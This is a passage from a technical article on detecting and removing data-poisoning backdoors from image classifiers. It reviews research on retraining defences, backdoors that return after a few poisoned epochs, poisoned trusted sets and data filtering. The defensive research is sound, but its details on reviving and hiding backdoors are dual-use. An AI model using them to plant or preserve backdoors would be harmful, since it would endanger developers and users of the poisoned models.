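- **Layers.** The earlier layers must be trainable, because freezing them may preserve the backdoor. On VGG-19, whose classifier has several layers, applying feature shift tuning to the last layer alone failed, and it worked only when extended to the whole classifier.

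### Backdoors that come back

A low success rate after retraining doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took models from which several methods had apparently removed the backdoor and trained them for five more epochs on 1,000 images. A few of these images had the trigger and the false label, fewer than 1% of the number in the original training set (fewer than 25 images for CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned).

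Attack success recovered quickly with every standard method they tested. Average recovery was about 82% for ANP and 85% for feature shift tuning, which the same group had proposed a year earlier. Clean models trained for the same five epochs did not learn the backdoor, so the poisoned images must have revived something still in the weights.

One approach kept attack success low, but it requires knowing the trigger. It retrains the model on triggered images with their correct labels. The sunflower with the square is now labelled "sunflower", so predicting the backdoor's target class raises the loss. On ResNet-18 with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this lowered attack success from 99% to 1.3%, and it was only 2.2% after the five epochs with poisoned images.

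To see why the other methods failed, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each model before and after removal:

$$W_t = (1-t)\,W_{\text{backdoored}} + t\,W_{\text{retrained}}$$

When the weights of a model retrained with the standard methods were mixed with those of the backdoored model, attack success exceeded 20% at a roughly even mix. When retraining included correctly labelled triggered images, attack success stayed at 2% or less until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model. Standard retraining had apparently stopped at the first weights where the trigger failed, and a few poisoned images were enough to restore the backdoor.

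They then built a defence that reconstructs an approximate trigger and retrains the model on correctly labelled images that carry it. The defence computes each gradient at a point partway back towards the backdoored model, which drives the weights further from that model. In the same CIFAR-10 test, attack success was 2.2% after removal and 4.6% after the five poisoned epochs. They claim an average attack success below 4.5% on all three of their datasets, but their figure for Tiny-ImageNet is 7.5%, and accuracy there fell by almost 5 points.

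This matters most if the developer keeps updating the model with scraped images, which gives the attacker an easy second chance to poison it. A model that is never trained again is safer, but still at some risk. Min and colleagues also found that suitably altered images could often reactivate the backdoor without further training, raising attack success by 66 points on average.

### A broader comparison from 2025

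In their 2025 experiments, Abad and colleagues tested two defences built on fine-tuning, but not plain fine-tuning itself. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model and uses it to guide the original, and I-BAU trains the model to resist simulated triggers. The results are averages on CIFAR-100 over four networks and up to five attacks, with default settings.

| Share of data poisoned | NAD: attack success | NAD: clean accuracy | I-BAU: attack success | I-BAU: clean accuracy |
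|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 68.3% | 0.6% | 39.6% |
| 0.5% | 32.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 33.2% | 64.5% | 24.6% | 40.2% |
| 5% | 20.5% | 61.8% | 25.9% | 38.6% |
| 20% | 25.0% | 62.1% | 26.2% | 38.2% |

NAD seems to do worse at low poison rates, as Min and colleagues' results would suggest, but this may be because the mix of attacks differs between rates. The clean-label attack Narcissus can poison at most one class, which is 1% of CIFAR-100, so it is included only in the rows for 0.5% and 1%. NAD lowered attack success to 1% or less against simple patches and blended patterns, so the average attack success comes mostly from harder triggers.

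I-BAU left a classifier with accuracy below 50%, even when there was no backdoor to remove. On ImageNet-1K, both defences severely reduced accuracy. A developer should therefore test the chosen defence on a clean model of the same size before relying on it.

### How much trusted data, and what if it is poisoned

Fifty clean images may be enough for a well-designed method. Feature shift tuning kept attack success below 2% on CIFAR-10 with 50 images, or five per class if evenly divided. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, Min and colleagues used 5% of the training set (2,500 and 5,000 images) because they expected a smaller set to hurt accuracy. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) report in *SAGE* that other defences that need verified images assume access to between 100 and 10,000.

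Those images have to be clean. Han and colleagues cite tests by Zeng and colleagues in which five defences of this kind failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. One performed worse than random guessing with a single poisoned image among 100. The tests with five poisoned epochs suggest that retraining has a similar weakness, since a "trusted" set with two dozen poisoned images among 1,000 is much like the set that restored the backdoors.

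A random sample of the suspicious data is therefore a bad choice. If 1% of the data is poisoned, 1,000 randomly drawn images contain about ten poisoned ones, and even a sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. Checking the sample by eye leaves most clean-label poison in place. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct. New photographs, or images collected before the attacker could have had access, are safer.

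Han and colleagues start from a few verified images of both kinds, clean and poisoned. Their method compares each training image with the verified ones, using a network trained on a different dataset. With $g_j = 1$ for a verified poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, the suspicion score of image $x$ is

$$g(x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(x,\,x_j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(x,\,x_j)}}$$

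where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of the hidden representations and $\tau$ determines how much the closest images dominate. Against triggerless attacks on CIFAR-10, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the data. Spreading the verified clean images over all classes mattered more than having many of them. The developer then trains on the cleaned data, so this is an alternative to repairing the model. It requires someone to have found at least one poisoned image, which in a clean-label attack may be the hardest part.

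A developer who has the training data but no trusted images can also filter the data and retrain. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) train a network to learn the backdoor and little else, then remove the images it classifies confidently. They sort the images by a loss proportional to $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability this network gives to an image's label, and mark an image as suspicious if $p_y$ is above one half. A second check returns clean images of the target class that were wrongly marked. They report attack success below 2% in the worst case. But the main tests used a poison rate of 10% for attacks with false labels, and training the first network to specialise in the backdoor may be much harder with far fewer poisoned images.

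### Judging the result when the trigger is unknown

A developer can't measure attack success for an unknown trigger but can rehearse the removal with a known one. The developer trains a second model on the same data with an added backdoor, retrains it in the same way, and measures the attack success that remains. The rehearsal should use a small patch and an image-wide pattern, each poisoning at most 1% of the data, since backdoors from heavy poisoning are easier to remove. Training for five more epochs with a few poisoned images then shows whether the backdoor comes back faster than a never-poisoned model learns it. If the known backdoors survive, the unknown one probably would too. If they disappear, the retraining method is promising, but the attacker may have used a more persistent trigger.

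The suspicious training data can provide more direct evidence. When retraining removes a backdoor that relies on false labels, the model's predictions no longer match those labels, so its accuracy on the poisoned data should fall by about the overall poison rate times the drop in attack success. For ResNet-50 and the square on Flowers, that is $0.018 \times (0.75 - 0.08)$, or 1.2 points. In Truong and colleagues' results, accuracy fell from 89% to 86% on the poisoned validation set and rose from 88% to 89% on the clean set. Such a small change is weak evidence in a single model, but the individual images can be informative.

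The developer can list every training image for which the old model predicted the given label but the new model doesn't. If the retraining worked, the images mislabelled as roses should be on that list, and someone looking through it may notice that they all have a black square. Once the trigger is known, the developer can measure attack success directly and retrain again with the correct labels on those images, as in the method that withstood renewed poisoning.

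If the list shows no common pattern, there may have been no backdoor, the retraining may have failed, or the attacker may have kept the true labels. Comparing reconstructed triggers for the old and new models can help, but reconstruction misses some kinds of trigger. Someone who has only a downloaded model can't make the list. They can add a known backdoor by fine-tuning and try to remove it, although it may be easier to remove than one from the original training. Where a wrong answer could do serious harm, a model trained from scratch on filtered data is a better choice than a repaired one.
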